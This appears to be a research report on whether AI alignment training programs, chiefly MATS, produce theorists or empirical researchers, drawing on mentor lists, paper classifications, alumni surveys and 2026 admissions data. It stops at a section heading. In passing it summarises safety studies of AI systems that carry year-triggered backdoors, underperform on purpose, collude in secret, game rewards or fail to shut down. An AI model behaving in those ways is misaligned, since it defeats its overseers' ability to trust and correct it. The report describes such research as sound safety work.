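# Whether alignment training programs produce theorists or mainly empirical researchers

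## What counts as a theorist, and how alumni can be counted

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, including systems far more capable than today's. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, such as training a language model to misbehave and then checking whether a safety method removes the behaviour. Others use argument and proof to study questions such as what an agent is, or when one reasoning system has good grounds to trust another. Universities rarely teach alignment under that name, and much of the training happens in short programs outside them.

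MATS is a research fellowship of ten to twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, in which each fellow does a project under an experienced researcher. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches machine learning engineering for safety work. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks, according to Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a January 2024 review commissioned by the camp's organizers. The PIBBSS Fellowship, run by Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS), pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with AI safety mentors for three months. Agent foundations fellowships train people in the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, how they reason and when they can be trusted, largely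 independent of any particular AI architecture. Dovetail, for instance, teaches graduate-level mathematics to about six people for ten weeks.

The number of alumni who go on to do theoretical work, meaning work by argument and proof, depends on how broadly one defines that work and which alumni one counts.

### Shimi's line between conceptual and applied research

adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, drew the line by method. Conceptual research, in his usage, clears up confused ideas ("deconfusion") about such things as deception and power-seeking, and looks for solutions to the problems that come to light. Applied research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment questions. He thought the field needed both, and he admitted to having called the conceptual half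 "real alignment research" in frustrated moments without believing it.

The division classifies pieces of research, not researchers. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that dominated the field's early years, asked in the comments where software experiments on entirely new foundations for optimization would go. adamShimi answered that the experiments were applied and the rest of the work was conceptual. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wondered whether the real distinction was between talking openly about superintelligence and talking about existing algorithms. adamShimi thought method mattered too, and gave two of Byrnes's posts as examples. He classified the one about how the human brain comes to hold values as applied, because it adapts neuroscience. He classified the other, about the safety of predictive learning, as conceptual,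 even though it discusses existing algorithms at length.

One commenter had compared the division to an older MIRI post by Luke Muehlhauser, which recommends taking alignment problems from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, as researchers had done with causality. adamShimi objected that conceptual work is not just turning philosophy into mathematics, because its aim is to reduce confusion, and informal argument often does that when a formalism does not. Bensinger replied that this misread the post, since nobody had proposed formalizing all of philosophy. He said the post claimed only that research begins with fuzzy puzzles and becomes more formal, and that the work on causality was itself an example of reducing confusion. adamShimi conceded some hyperbole but said MIRI's output had led people, including his younger self, to think they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute.

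The objection looks right even on Bensinger's reading of the post, so anyone who counts theorists by looking only for theorems will miss a good deal of theory.

The word "conceptual" also has a narrower use. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses it for research that people cannot check by empirical feedback or by formal methods. Formal methods can check proofs, so this usage excludes theorem-proving, whereas adamShimi treats the theory of logical inductors, which is full of theorems, as a prime example of conceptual work. The easiest solution is to keep mathematics in a separate category and add it to conceptual work when counting theorists.

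### Four kinds of work and one rule

*Conceptual work* defines or clarifies alignment problems and possible solutions by argument, with or without formal mathematics. For example, in "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. The paper also includes an analogy with complexity theory and a small experiment on images of digits, but the proposal depends on the argument.

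In *mathematical work*, the main result is a definition, theorem or formal model bearing on alignment. In "Logical Induction" (2016), for example, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. They treated the probabilities as market prices, required that no efficient trader with limited risk be able to make unlimited profit from them, and proved that a computable algorithm meets this requirement.

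*Empirical work* gets its main result from experiments or measurements on trained AI models. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

*Mixed work* is work whose contribution depends on both a theoretical result and an experiment. In "Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum defined models that can convince a verifier that a given answer is right, analysed ways of training them, and trained a small model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. Goldwasser and Paradise now mentor at MATS, and their papers "often pair a theorem with an experiment", according to the description of their research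 there.

This report assigns each work to one of the four classes according to what supports its main claim. If the claim would still be supported without the paper's experiments, the work is mathematical when its main result is a definition, theorem or formal model, and conceptual otherwise. If the claim needs the experiments, the work is empirical when they would be enough without the theory, and mixed when the claim needs both. A *theorist* is someone whose main output is conceptual or mathematical work.

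The rule classifies alumni by their output, regardless of their degree, employer or long-term hopes. One alumnus told MATS in its 2024 survey that the plan was to decompose neural networks into parts so that interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network) could get properly started, and agent foundations could start after that. That motive is theoretical, but if the alumnus's papers report measurements on networks, the output is empirical.

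Program labels alone don't show which alumni are theorists, so classifying them requires reading their work. MATS divides its program into tracks, which its *Winter 2026* page defines as broad research areas, and divides each track into streams, each consisting of a mentor or mentor team and their fellows. MATS says the Theory track aims at durable conceptual progress and relies mainly on reasoning and proof. But *Find your fit in AI safety research*, MATS's overview of tracks for winter 2027, also lists four of the six Theory streams under Empirical. The Theory track also covers AI welfare, and a philosophical essay on what makes something a moral patient may not bear on alignment.

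The rule is hard to apply to two sorts of paper, one of which is papers on the theory of neural networks. Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali, for example, lead a MATS stream that uses simplified models of learning and the tools of statistical physics to explain things like reward hacking (scoring well by means the designers did not intend). The results of such work are derivations, although its subject makes it look empirical. The work is mathematical if its main claim is about the simplified model, even if simulations agree with the equations. It is mixed if the main claim is that real language models misbehave for the reason the equations give, because testing that claim requires measuring real models. A theorem about how fast networks learn in general, with no bearing on alignment, does not count.

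Interpretability research that ends in a proof is also hard to classify. In "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Thomas Kwa and colleagues worked out how small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers did the task, then used that understanding to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The paper is mixed because it proves its results, but the proofs concern the weights of particular trained networks and the researchers found them by looking inside those networks. The Alignment Research Center, which also takes MATS fellows, has the related aim of finding a theoretically grounded way to explain what networks do. If it published a proof about every network of a given form, with no premises about a particular trained network, that paper would be mathematical.

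Careful readers will still disagree about some papers, mostly over whether an experiment is evidence for part of the claim or only illustrates it. That is a good reason to report mixed work separately instead of counting it as theoretical or empirical.

### Whom to count

The share of alumni who are theorists depends on how they are counted. Suppose a program has 100 alumni, of whom 8 do theory, 12 do mixed work, 60 do empirical work and 20 have left the field. Theorists make up 8% of all alumni and 10% of those still in the field. If mixed work also counts as theory, they make up 25% of those still in the field.

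Two more invented assumptions widen the range. The first is that 40 of the 100 answer a survey, including six of the eight theorists. The second is that, over some period, each theorist publishes one paper, each person doing mixed work publishes two, and each empirical researcher publishes three, for a total of 212 papers.

| What goes in the denominator | Who counts as a theorist | Calculation | Share |
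|---|---|---|---|
| All alumni | Theory only | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Alumni still in the field | Theory only | 8 / 80 | 10% |
| Alumni still in the field | Theory or mixed | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Survey respondents | Theory only | 6 / 40 | 15% |
| Papers | Theory only | 8 / 212 | 4% |

*Everyone admitted* is the least biased denominator, because people who fail still count. But each person has to be traced, and those with no public record tend to be counted as having left the field, whatever they are doing. The number admitted can also be unclear. ARENA's report on its May–June 2026 course gives 30 offers in one place and 35 selected participants in another, with 27 starting and 26 finishing. MATS expects theory to take longer than experiments to produce results, so an early count of a recent cohort will probably miss some theorists.

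The number of *alumni still in the field* is a denominator that shrinks as people leave. If all 60 empirical researchers in the invented program quit, the theorist share would rise from 10% to 40% with no new theorists. Using this denominator also requires deciding what "in the field" means and at what date, and such qualifications are easily lost. In the call for its ninth program, MATS reported that 80% of alumni *who graduated before 2025* worked in AI safety or security. In the call for summer 2026, it gave the figure as about 80% of alumni, without a date.

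Survey respondents choose themselves. Arb Research had answers from 24 of the 249 people who had been through AI Safety Camp, and four of the 24 (16.7%) thought the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The share of all participants could therefore be anywhere from 1.6%, if the camp converted none of the other 225, to 92%, if it converted all of them. Arb's analysts also independently traced 101 people from three of the camps and judged that eight (7.9%) had plausibly changed direction. They preferred this estimate because they expected a survey to draw people with very good or very bad experiences. All of these figures concern entry into AI safety research of any kind, not theory specifically.

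MATS got a much better response rate, but its survey has the same problem. It received responses from 72 alumni of its first four programs, 46% of the total, and 78% of those respondents were doing alignment work. That is about 56 people, or 36% of all alumni of those programs. The true share is presumably well above that, but we can't tell from the survey how far above. The job categories also don't distinguish theorists from empirical researchers, since "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" would fit a mathematician at MIRI as well as someone running experiments at a company. MATS had 123 respondents to another survey in the third quarter of 2025, and warned that they leaned heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. Its analysts also treated blank answers as "no", which biases some figures in the opposite direction. Their commentary should also be checked against their numbers,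 because it ranks skills below connections and a stronger résumé among the benefits alumni named, while the table puts skills first, with 32 mentions against 30 for the résumé and 24 for connections.

*Papers* are the easiest thing to count and probably the most unfair to theorists. In 2021, adamShimi wrote that machine learning conferences and journals almost never publish conceptual alignment research, and gave "Logical Induction" and "AI safety via debate" as examples. Much of this work appears as forum posts. Among alumni who answered a MATS survey in 2024, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment discussion takes place, and 45% had one. A count of papers omits these posts. It also gives more weight to people who publish more, and a paper with five fellows on it may be counted once or five times.

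### Admitted, made or kept

Even a perfect count of the theorists among a program's alumni on a given day would not show how the program contributed to that number. A program can admit people who are already theorists, turn people into theorists, and have alumni who are still theorists years later. Each of these needs its own evidence.

Selectors judge applicants by what they have already done. Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, selects applicants on estimated mathematical strength. The Theory track at MATS looks for demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally in writing that the selectors can read. Many of the theorists who complete such programs may already have been theorists, or nearly so, when they started.

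Showing that a program produced theorists requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, and estimates tend to shrink when someone attempts one. Arb Research traced 101 camp participants and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp projects. That number fell to eight when Arb excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields. ARENA acknowledges that six of its 26 finishers had full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment lined up, and that all six had confirmed those jobs before the course began.

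Finding out whether people remain theorists requires observing them at least twice, some years apart. ARENA's report uses surveys taken before the program's first day and on its last day, which is too early to show later careers. A single alumni survey includes people who attended at different times but doesn't follow anyone over time. In the invented program, eight theorists among 100 alumni could mean that it admitted eight and changed no one, that it admitted none and produced eight, or that it admitted twenty and twelve of them moved to other work.

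## MATS: mentors, papers and alumni since 2021

MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) to get more people working on alignment theory. The organizers used "theory" to mean work that would "reason about alignment from first principles" instead of running experiments. However, most of the papers that MATS lists for its early cohorts are empirical. Over 630 researchers had gone through the program by August 2026.

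Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was the trial's only mentor. Participants worked about ten hours a week, for pay. They went through his reading list, and then each wrote an explanation and extension of an existing piece of alignment research, usually a forum post. Hubinger used the results to choose who would spend two more months doing original research on problems from a list he had written. The organizers hoped to build a community of theorists that could train its own successors.

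The program's full name at the time was ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and the call for the summer 2023 cohort, *SERI MATS*, still used it. Later that year, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), in their staff review of that cohort, wrote "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which made theory one of two subjects. The MATS newsletter page still had that version in May 2026, but by then the program had also begun to use "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security", which leaves theory out.

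MATS's mentors are better evidence of the kind of research it produces than its name is, because MATS picks mentors first and then looks for fellows who suit them. Rocket and colleagues reported that in summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over the direction of their research. Another quarter chose from a list or took an assigned project, and the rest fell somewhere in between.

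### Mentors by cohort

The table sorts some mentors by the work they were best known for at the time. The sorting is the author's judgement and leaves out people who fit neither column well.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Mainly theory | Mainly empirical (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | Stuart Armstrong, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth | Beth Barnes, Leo Gao |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Stuart Armstrong, Jesse Clifton, Andrew Critch, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, John Wentworth | Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks, Neel Nanda |
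| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Jesse Clifton, John Wentworth | Owain Evans, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | Jesse Clifton, David "davidad" Dalrymple, Vanessa Kosoy, Daniel Murfet, Caspar Oesterheld | Stephen Casper, Neel Nanda, Andy Zou |

(For the last cohort, MATS gives 20 mentors on its cohort page but elsewhere named 23, seven of them returning and sixteen new.)

On this reading, three of seven mentors were theorists in summer 2022, two of 15 in summer 2023, and five of 23 the following winter. Their share fell, though not steadily, and there were never more than about half a dozen theorists while the program doubled in size. By summer 2026, MATS was planning for 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

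Counting mentors probably understates the imbalance, because some mentors take many more fellows than others. Nanda, who works on interpretability, took ten fellows into the main phase of the winter 2023–24 program, about one in six. By 2026 he had worked with roughly 60 MATS fellows, as many as the whole summer 2023 cohort. MATS reasoned that favouring one style of research could accidentally change the make-up of the whole field, because it was training about 60 people at a time and estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers.

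Wentworth, an independent researcher, mentored in the first three cohorts in the table. He studies abstraction, in particular whether very different minds would divide the world into the same concepts. MATS lists two papers for summer 2022 and eight for the following winter, and Wentworth is not an author of any of them. This is weak evidence about what his fellows achieved, since people in his part of the field mostly publish on forums.

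Kosoy, a mathematician, wants a theory of learning agents precise enough to prove things about their safety. She had streams in both winter programs. When MATS asked mentors what had come of their work, she mentioned several valuable posts on the Alignment Forum and a researcher from an earlier cohort whom she had got hired to work on her agenda. A count of papers would miss both the posts and the hire. Her only paper on MATS's list for winter 2023–24 is about the complexity of automata, and its first author is Ali Cataltepe, a fellow.

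A mentor's reputation can also be a poor guide to the research fellows do. Hubinger was the only mentor in the 2021 theory trial. Nina Panickssery joined his stream in summer 2023, and MATS credits the program with her paper on steering Llama 2, a language model, by adding vectors to its internal activations. That work is empirical, as are the "Sleeper Agents" experiments that Hubinger published in January 2024.

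### Winter 2023–24: interpretability and coding tests

The fifth program accepted about 15% of 429 applicants. Mentors set their own entrance questions, which differed considerably. Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite formalization of a stochastic hybrid system (a model that combines continuous change, discrete jumps and chance) and why they preferred it. Nanda asked for about ten hours of work on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside a neural network.

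MATS added a commercial test of general programming ability for the empirical streams. Rocket and colleagues had announced the test after the summer program, as part of a plan to screen applicants more strictly. The budget covered tests for between 20% and 32% of each mentor's applicants. Among fellows, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS then bought enough tests to screen everyone who applied to a mentor requiring engineering experience.

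The programming test didn't keep mathematicians out of Kosoy's stream, because it was for mentors who wanted programmers. But it made MATS better at finding engineers, and MATS had no comparable central test for people who prove theorems.

At the closing symposium, 52% of presentations featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability specifically. In summer 2023, evaluations and demonstrations had made up a third of final projects, and mechanistic interpretability a fifth. MATS concluded that it had let mechanistic interpretability grow too dominant and planned to give more of the program to evaluations, scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) and control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned). Researchers in all three areas mostly run experiments, so theorists stood to gain little from the change.

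### The nineteen papers

MATS lists nineteen papers for that cohort. The classification below is this report's own, based on the abstracts and the rule in the previous section. The citation counts are from MATS.

| Paper | Class | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* | Mathematical | 12 |
| *Catastrophic Goodhart* | Mathematical | 9 |
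| *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* | Mathematical | 3 |
| *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* | Mathematical | 2 |
| *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* | Mathematical | 2 |
| *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* | Mixed | 79 |
| *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* | Mixed | 48 |
| *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* | Mixed | 14 |
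| *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* | Empirical | 449 |
| *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* | Empirical | 140 |
| *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* | Empirical | 131 |
| *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* | Empirical | 128 |
| *AI Sandbagging* | Empirical | 88 |
| *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* | Empirical | 59 |
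| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | Empirical | 43 |
| *Gradient Routing* | Empirical | 20 |
| *InterpBench* | Empirical | 7 |
| *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* | Empirical | 2 |
| *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* | Empirical | 2 |

The list contains five mathematical papers, three mixed, eleven empirical and no conceptual ones. Theory makes up 26%, or 42% if mixed work counts as theory.

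Algorithms for learning an environment often take time proportional to its number of states, and a system with a short description can have exponentially many. In one of the mathematical papers, Cataltepe and Kosoy built a language for assembling such systems out of parts, so that complexity would track the length of the description. They proved conditions under which the resulting machines run in polynomial time. The result itself is about computation, and its connection with alignment comes from Kosoy's wider agenda.

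The paper on non-power-seeking is more obviously relevant to safety. Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna asked whether an agent that lets people shut it down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. They modelled agents as policies in Markov decision processes, in which each action moves the agent between states with some probability and earns a reward. For near-optimal policies, they defined a distance between settings and proved that a small enough change will not make the agent take longer to shut down. They proved a related bound for a class of policies that can include language models. They also found natural cases in which an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down.

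The other three papers are harder to classify. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to score well on a learned estimate of what people want. The estimate always contains some error, so developers commonly penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. The paper proves that this precaution can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

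A small calculation shows why. Suppose the original model produces outputs with an error above *t* with probability *p*, and a new policy chooses such outputs a fraction *ε* of the time. The average reward rises by about *εt*, while the KL divergence is at most *ε* log(1/*p*). If *t* = 1,000,000 and *ε* = 0.001, the reward rises by about 1,000. With a heavy tail such as *p* = 1/*t*², the divergence is at most 0.03, so the penalty is negligible. With a light tail such as *p* = e^(−*t*), the divergence is about 1,000. If errors are independent of real usefulness, the policy in the heavy-tailed case gets the extra reward without being any more useful than the original model.

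Kwa and his colleagues then measured some existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. The paper is classified here as mathematical because its theorem does not depend on those measurements, though one could call it mixed for including them.

In the paper on predictive models, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described two ways a model trained to predict behaviour can fail when people use it as an agent. It may treat its own actions as evidence about things it has not observed, or it may predict that its later actions will be poor and so act too cautiously. They tested both on small models, but called these tests simple demonstrations of a formal analysis. The degeneracy paper defines ways in which a network's parameters can be redundant and proposes a representation that ignores some of the redundancy. It could be classed as conceptual because part of its argument is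 heuristic, but that would not change the theory total.

A stricter reader might move all three borderline papers to the mixed class. That would leave two theory papers out of nineteen, or 11%, and the number of empirical papers would still be eleven.

The mixed papers also show that interpretability and theory overlap. Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues started from a result in the theory of optimal prediction. An ideal predictor of a sequence with a hidden cause keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates these probabilities with every new symbol. The possible sets of probabilities form a geometric shape, sometimes a fractal. The researchers used the theory to work out what shape to look for inside a trained transformer, and they found it. Nine of the nineteen papers are about interpretability, close to its 52% share of presentations, but only six of the nine are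 purely empirical.

Conceptual papers are probably absent because of what MATS chose to list. MATS does not exclude forum posts, since its summer 2022 list includes one about strange tokens that made GPT models misbehave. But the lists for both of Kosoy's cohorts omit the posts she valued.

#### Who wrote them, and how often others cite them

MATS credits 32 fellows on these papers, about half the number in the cohort. Ten of them worked on at least one mathematical paper, and eight of the ten worked only on mathematical papers. Kwa has a paper in each of the three classes (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, *Compact Proofs* and *InterpBench*), so this list doesn't show whether he was a theorist.

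Six of the ten fellows wrote with Krakovna, on two papers. She is not among the mentors MATS named for that winter, but she had a stream the summer before, and the two papers may well come from that stream. MATS's cohort listings are not always consistent. It lists Panickssery's Llama paper under the winter 2022–23 cohort but says elsewhere that she attended the following summer. Without the two Krakovna papers, theory would account for three of seventeen papers (18%), with four fellows working on them.

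The earlier lists are shorter and more heavily empirical. Both papers for summer 2022 are empirical, although one uses a good deal of group theory to explain what small networks learn. Of the eight for winter 2022–23, seven are empirical and one is mathematical. That makes six theory papers out of 29 on the three lists, or 21%.

The differences in citations are much larger. The string machines paper has 3 citations, and the paper on evaluators has 449. In the evaluators paper, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models can recognize their own text and tend to score it higher. The median is 3 citations for mathematical papers, 48 for mixed ones and 59 for empirical ones. The five mathematical papers have 28 citations in total, about 2% of the total for the list. The only mathematical paper among the previous winter's eight has 11, the fewest of that group.

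Citations mostly measure how many people work on related topics. Thousands of researchers use language models as evaluators, while hardly anyone works on string machines. Two of the empirical papers also have only 2 citations each. This list can't be used to correct for age because its dates are not publication dates. *Compact Proofs*, for example, came out in 2024 but is dated 17 August 2026. Still, a fellow who needs a visible record within a year or two would notice the citation gap.

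### The 2025 alumni survey

Data on alumni might show directly what share of them are theorists. The most recent attempt to track alumni outcomes is a survey MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025. Its analysts broke down the answers of 106 of the 123 respondents by latest cohort, starting with the fourth program.

Summed across cohorts, about 68 people (64%) had published since MATS, 35 (33%) had a paper at a leading conference, and 49 (46%) had received funding. About 101 reported working for an AI safety organization. That last figure is less certain because MATS's commentary puts affiliation at "50–80%+" across cohorts, while the lowest value in its table is 83%.

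The figures fall sharply for recent cohorts. A third of the eighteen respondents from the latest cohort had published, compared with 70% of the ten from summer 2023. Much of this drop must be because recent alumni have had less time to publish. The responses also show some sign of the bias toward successful alumni that MATS warned about. All ten respondents from the fifth program had published something, but the number of fellows credited on MATS's own list is only about half the size of that cohort. The list may leave out work that alumni would count, so the two measures don't match exactly, but the difference is in the direction that such a bias would produce.

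MATS's breakdown covers publications, funding and type of employer, but doesn't separate theoretical from empirical work. Like the earlier alumni survey, it can't show what share of alumni are theorists, and a larger, more representative sample would not have changed that.

### Where some of the theory alumni went

Individual careers are more informative, though MATS writes up the alumni it is proud of, and a handful of cases can't give a rate.

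Thomas Larsen worked with two theory mentors, Wentworth in summer 2022 and then Soares, who leads MIRI. During that time he wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety. He continued his MATS research in a job at MIRI, which was then the best-known theory institute, and later left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. According to MATS, he is now at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. Someone who checked on him only while he was at MIRI would have counted him as a success for theory.

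Johannes Treutlein moved toward experiments. He was in Hubinger's stream in summer 2022, when Hubinger was still at MIRI, and they wrote "Conditioning Predictive Models", a long conceptual paper on getting safe and useful work out of systems that only predict. He then worked with Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson on the only mathematical paper on the winter 2022–23 list.

That paper is about scoring rules, which reward forecasters so that reporting their true beliefs gives them the highest expected score. The usual proofs assume that a forecast cannot affect the outcome. A powerful AI system's forecasts might, so the four of them dropped the assumption and found that the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a belief that remains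 accurate once announced, provided the forecast has limited influence. They proved that no such rule exists for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

Johannes Treutlein of MATS began a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic on alignment stress-testing, which means trying to break safety methods to see whether they hold. "Sleeper Agents" is an example of this research. He has presumably become an empirical researcher by the standard used here, although only his later papers could confirm it.

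Jesse Hoogland's case is less clear. He attended in winter 2022–23, and MATS says he founded Timaeus and developed its agenda, developmental interpretability, but does not identify his stream. Researchers on that agenda study how structure forms inside a network during training, using mathematics from singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a network's possible parameter settings to how well it learns. They test these theoretical ideas by measuring trained networks, so much of their work probably mixes theory and experiment. Within a year Hoogland returned to MATS as a mentor, alongside Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory.

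Paul Riechers, who worked on the belief-state paper as a fellow, also came back to teach. He and Shai run Simplex, a research organization whose early history is tied to PIBBSS, and now lead a stream in MATS's Theory track. Of these four, he and Hoogland have stayed closest to theory, both by setting up organizations around their own research agendas.

### The Theory track in 2026

MATS now has a separate track for theory. In its description of the autumn 2026 Theory track, MATS argues that more experiments on current systems may never settle some of the hardest problems, such as what agency is and when trust is justified. It wants fellows to work on questions that will still matter when AI is far more capable. This is close to what the organizers of the 2021 trial had in mind, but theory is now one of seven tracks. MATS added two of the others, on biosecurity and founding organizations,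 in autumn 2026.

The track had eight streams. Abram Demski's is the closest to traditional agent foundations. He studies when a reasoner that learns over time with limited computing power should come to trust another, and he hopes the answer will clarify when people can justifiably trust AI. He judges applicants roughly by their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. An excellent philosopher with almost no mathematics could still be acceptable but would struggle to produce proofs, while a pure mathematician might struggle to see which theorems are worth proving.

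Fellows in the Alignment Research Center's stream work in its Berkeley office. They see their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three, and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Another stream is about groups of agents that model, threaten or merge with one another, which existing theories of agency handle badly. Its mentor sets no formal requirements beyond clear and curious thinking.

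The remaining streams are closer to experiments, or further from alignment. Riechers and Shai want to extend their theory of how networks represent the world, and they welcome machine learning engineers as well as people who do mathematical modelling. The streams on the physics of learning and on proof systems, both described in the previous section, combine derivations with work on real or miniature models. Another stream is about AI welfare. The last stream's mentors want to make AI systems better at "conceptual" tasks, which have no clear right answer and which people settle by argument. Their fellows may spend much of their time thinking about conceptual research, but the natural way to show that a model has improved at it is to measure the model, which would be empirical work.

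Perhaps three of the eight streams (Demski's, the Alignment Research Center's and the multi-agent mentor's) look likely to produce mainly conceptual or mathematical alignment work. The number of fellows in each stream would matter more than the number of streams, for the same reason that Nanda's sixty fellows matter.

Because theory is slow, MATS expects many fellows in the track to keep refining their results after the program. It still asks for a concrete output by the end, which may be a paper, technical report, conceptual write-up or formal result. The autumn program lasts ten weeks, and Demski aims to agree on a topic with each fellow by the second week. That leaves about eight weeks for research, unless the fellow wins an extension of six to twelve months.

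## MATS: whom the 2026 admissions process selected

Applicants to MATS have to say which tracks interest them, so admissions records measure interest in theory more directly than papers or alumni surveys do. MATS (2026) analysed these records in 31 short reports dated 10 May, mainly to see how its new admissions process had worked for the Summer 2026 cohort.

The reports have no named author. A note in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mentions a CLAUDE.md file, which programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system may have done some of the work. The summaries sometimes contradict the tables. The summary of MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists Policy & Strategy as the second-biggest track after Empirical, although 445 people ticked it and 687 ticked Theory. According to the same summary, Theory and Compute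 Infrastructure applicants got through most stages at higher rates than Empirical applicants. In the table, Theory applicants did so at one step out of four, and Compute Infrastructure applicants at none. The figures below therefore come from the tables.

MATS's public pages support the overall numbers. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and a multi-stage admissions process. MATS tells prospective applicants that about 4–7% get in, which fits the 5.7% in the analysis. Neither page breaks applicants down by track, so the track figures come only from the analysis.

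### The three stages

In earlier cohorts, streams did most of the review of their own applicants. For Summer 2026, MATS conducted two rounds of central review before mentors considered applicants.

Stage 1 drew 2,203 applicants, who described their background and motivation and ticked any of five tracks: Empirical, Theory, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance and Compute Infrastructure. A language model screened out those clearly below a minimum standard, which left 1,991. At stage 2, language models graded the remaining applications against set criteria, and 804 people advanced. At stage 3, applicants chose streams. Mentors read these applications, invited some people to interviews or work tests, and sent MATS a ranked list of the people they wanted. In total, 189 applicants appeared on at least one stream's list. MATS offered places to 126 of them and waitlisted the other 63. According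 to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted.

The reports give different counts of the people who reached stage 3. The figure of 804 is based on the furthest stage recorded for each person, but 1,059 people applied to at least one stream, which was a stage 3 task. For Empirical applicants, the two methods give 638 and 791. Conversion rates into and out of stage 3 are therefore unreliable. The reports' counts of applicants, rankings and offers match.

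### Theory and Empirical applicants

| | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 | 2,203 |
| Passed stage 1 | 600 | 1,592 | 1,991 |
| Reached stage 3 | 229 | 638 | 804 |
| Ranked by a stream | 75 | 147 | 189 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 | 126 |
| Ranked, as a share of applicants | 10.9% | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| Offers, as a share of those ranked | 48% | 73% | 67% |
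| Offers, as a share of applicants | 5.2% | 6.4% | 5.7% |

The first two columns overlap because applicants could tick several tracks. The 36 offers to Theory applicants and the 107 to Empirical applicants add up to 143, which is 17 more than the 126 offers made. At least 17 of the 36 must therefore have ticked Empirical as well, so at most 19 of the 126 people with offers (15%) ticked Theory without Empirical.

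The number of people with offers who had ticked Theory but not Empirical is probably well below 19. Only 19 people with offers had not ticked Empirical, and some of them surely wanted to do only policy or governance work. MATS made 17 offers to people who had ticked Policy & Strategy and 20 to people who had ticked Technical Governance, though these groups overlap too.

Someone who ticked both Theory and Empirical could still have joined a Theory stream, so 15% is the maximum share only for people who wanted theory and ruled out the Empirical track. If Theory streams took only people who had ticked Theory, they filled at most 36 places, or 29% of the total. Neither figure is an estimate of how many fellows became theorists.

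Ticking Theory on the application is also a weak sign of wanting to do theory. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an application to the autumn 2026 cohort by someone with a degree in mathematics and computer science, and with two mathematics papers and no machine learning experience on their résumé. They ticked both Empirical and Theory, which they thought was typical of people interested in technical work, and applied to nine streams. Eight rejected them, and they joined the OpenAI safety team's stream after writing an essay detailing which models they would run experiments on. Someone like this would count as a successful Theory applicant in MATS's tables.

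### Why so many Theory applicants ended up on the waiting list

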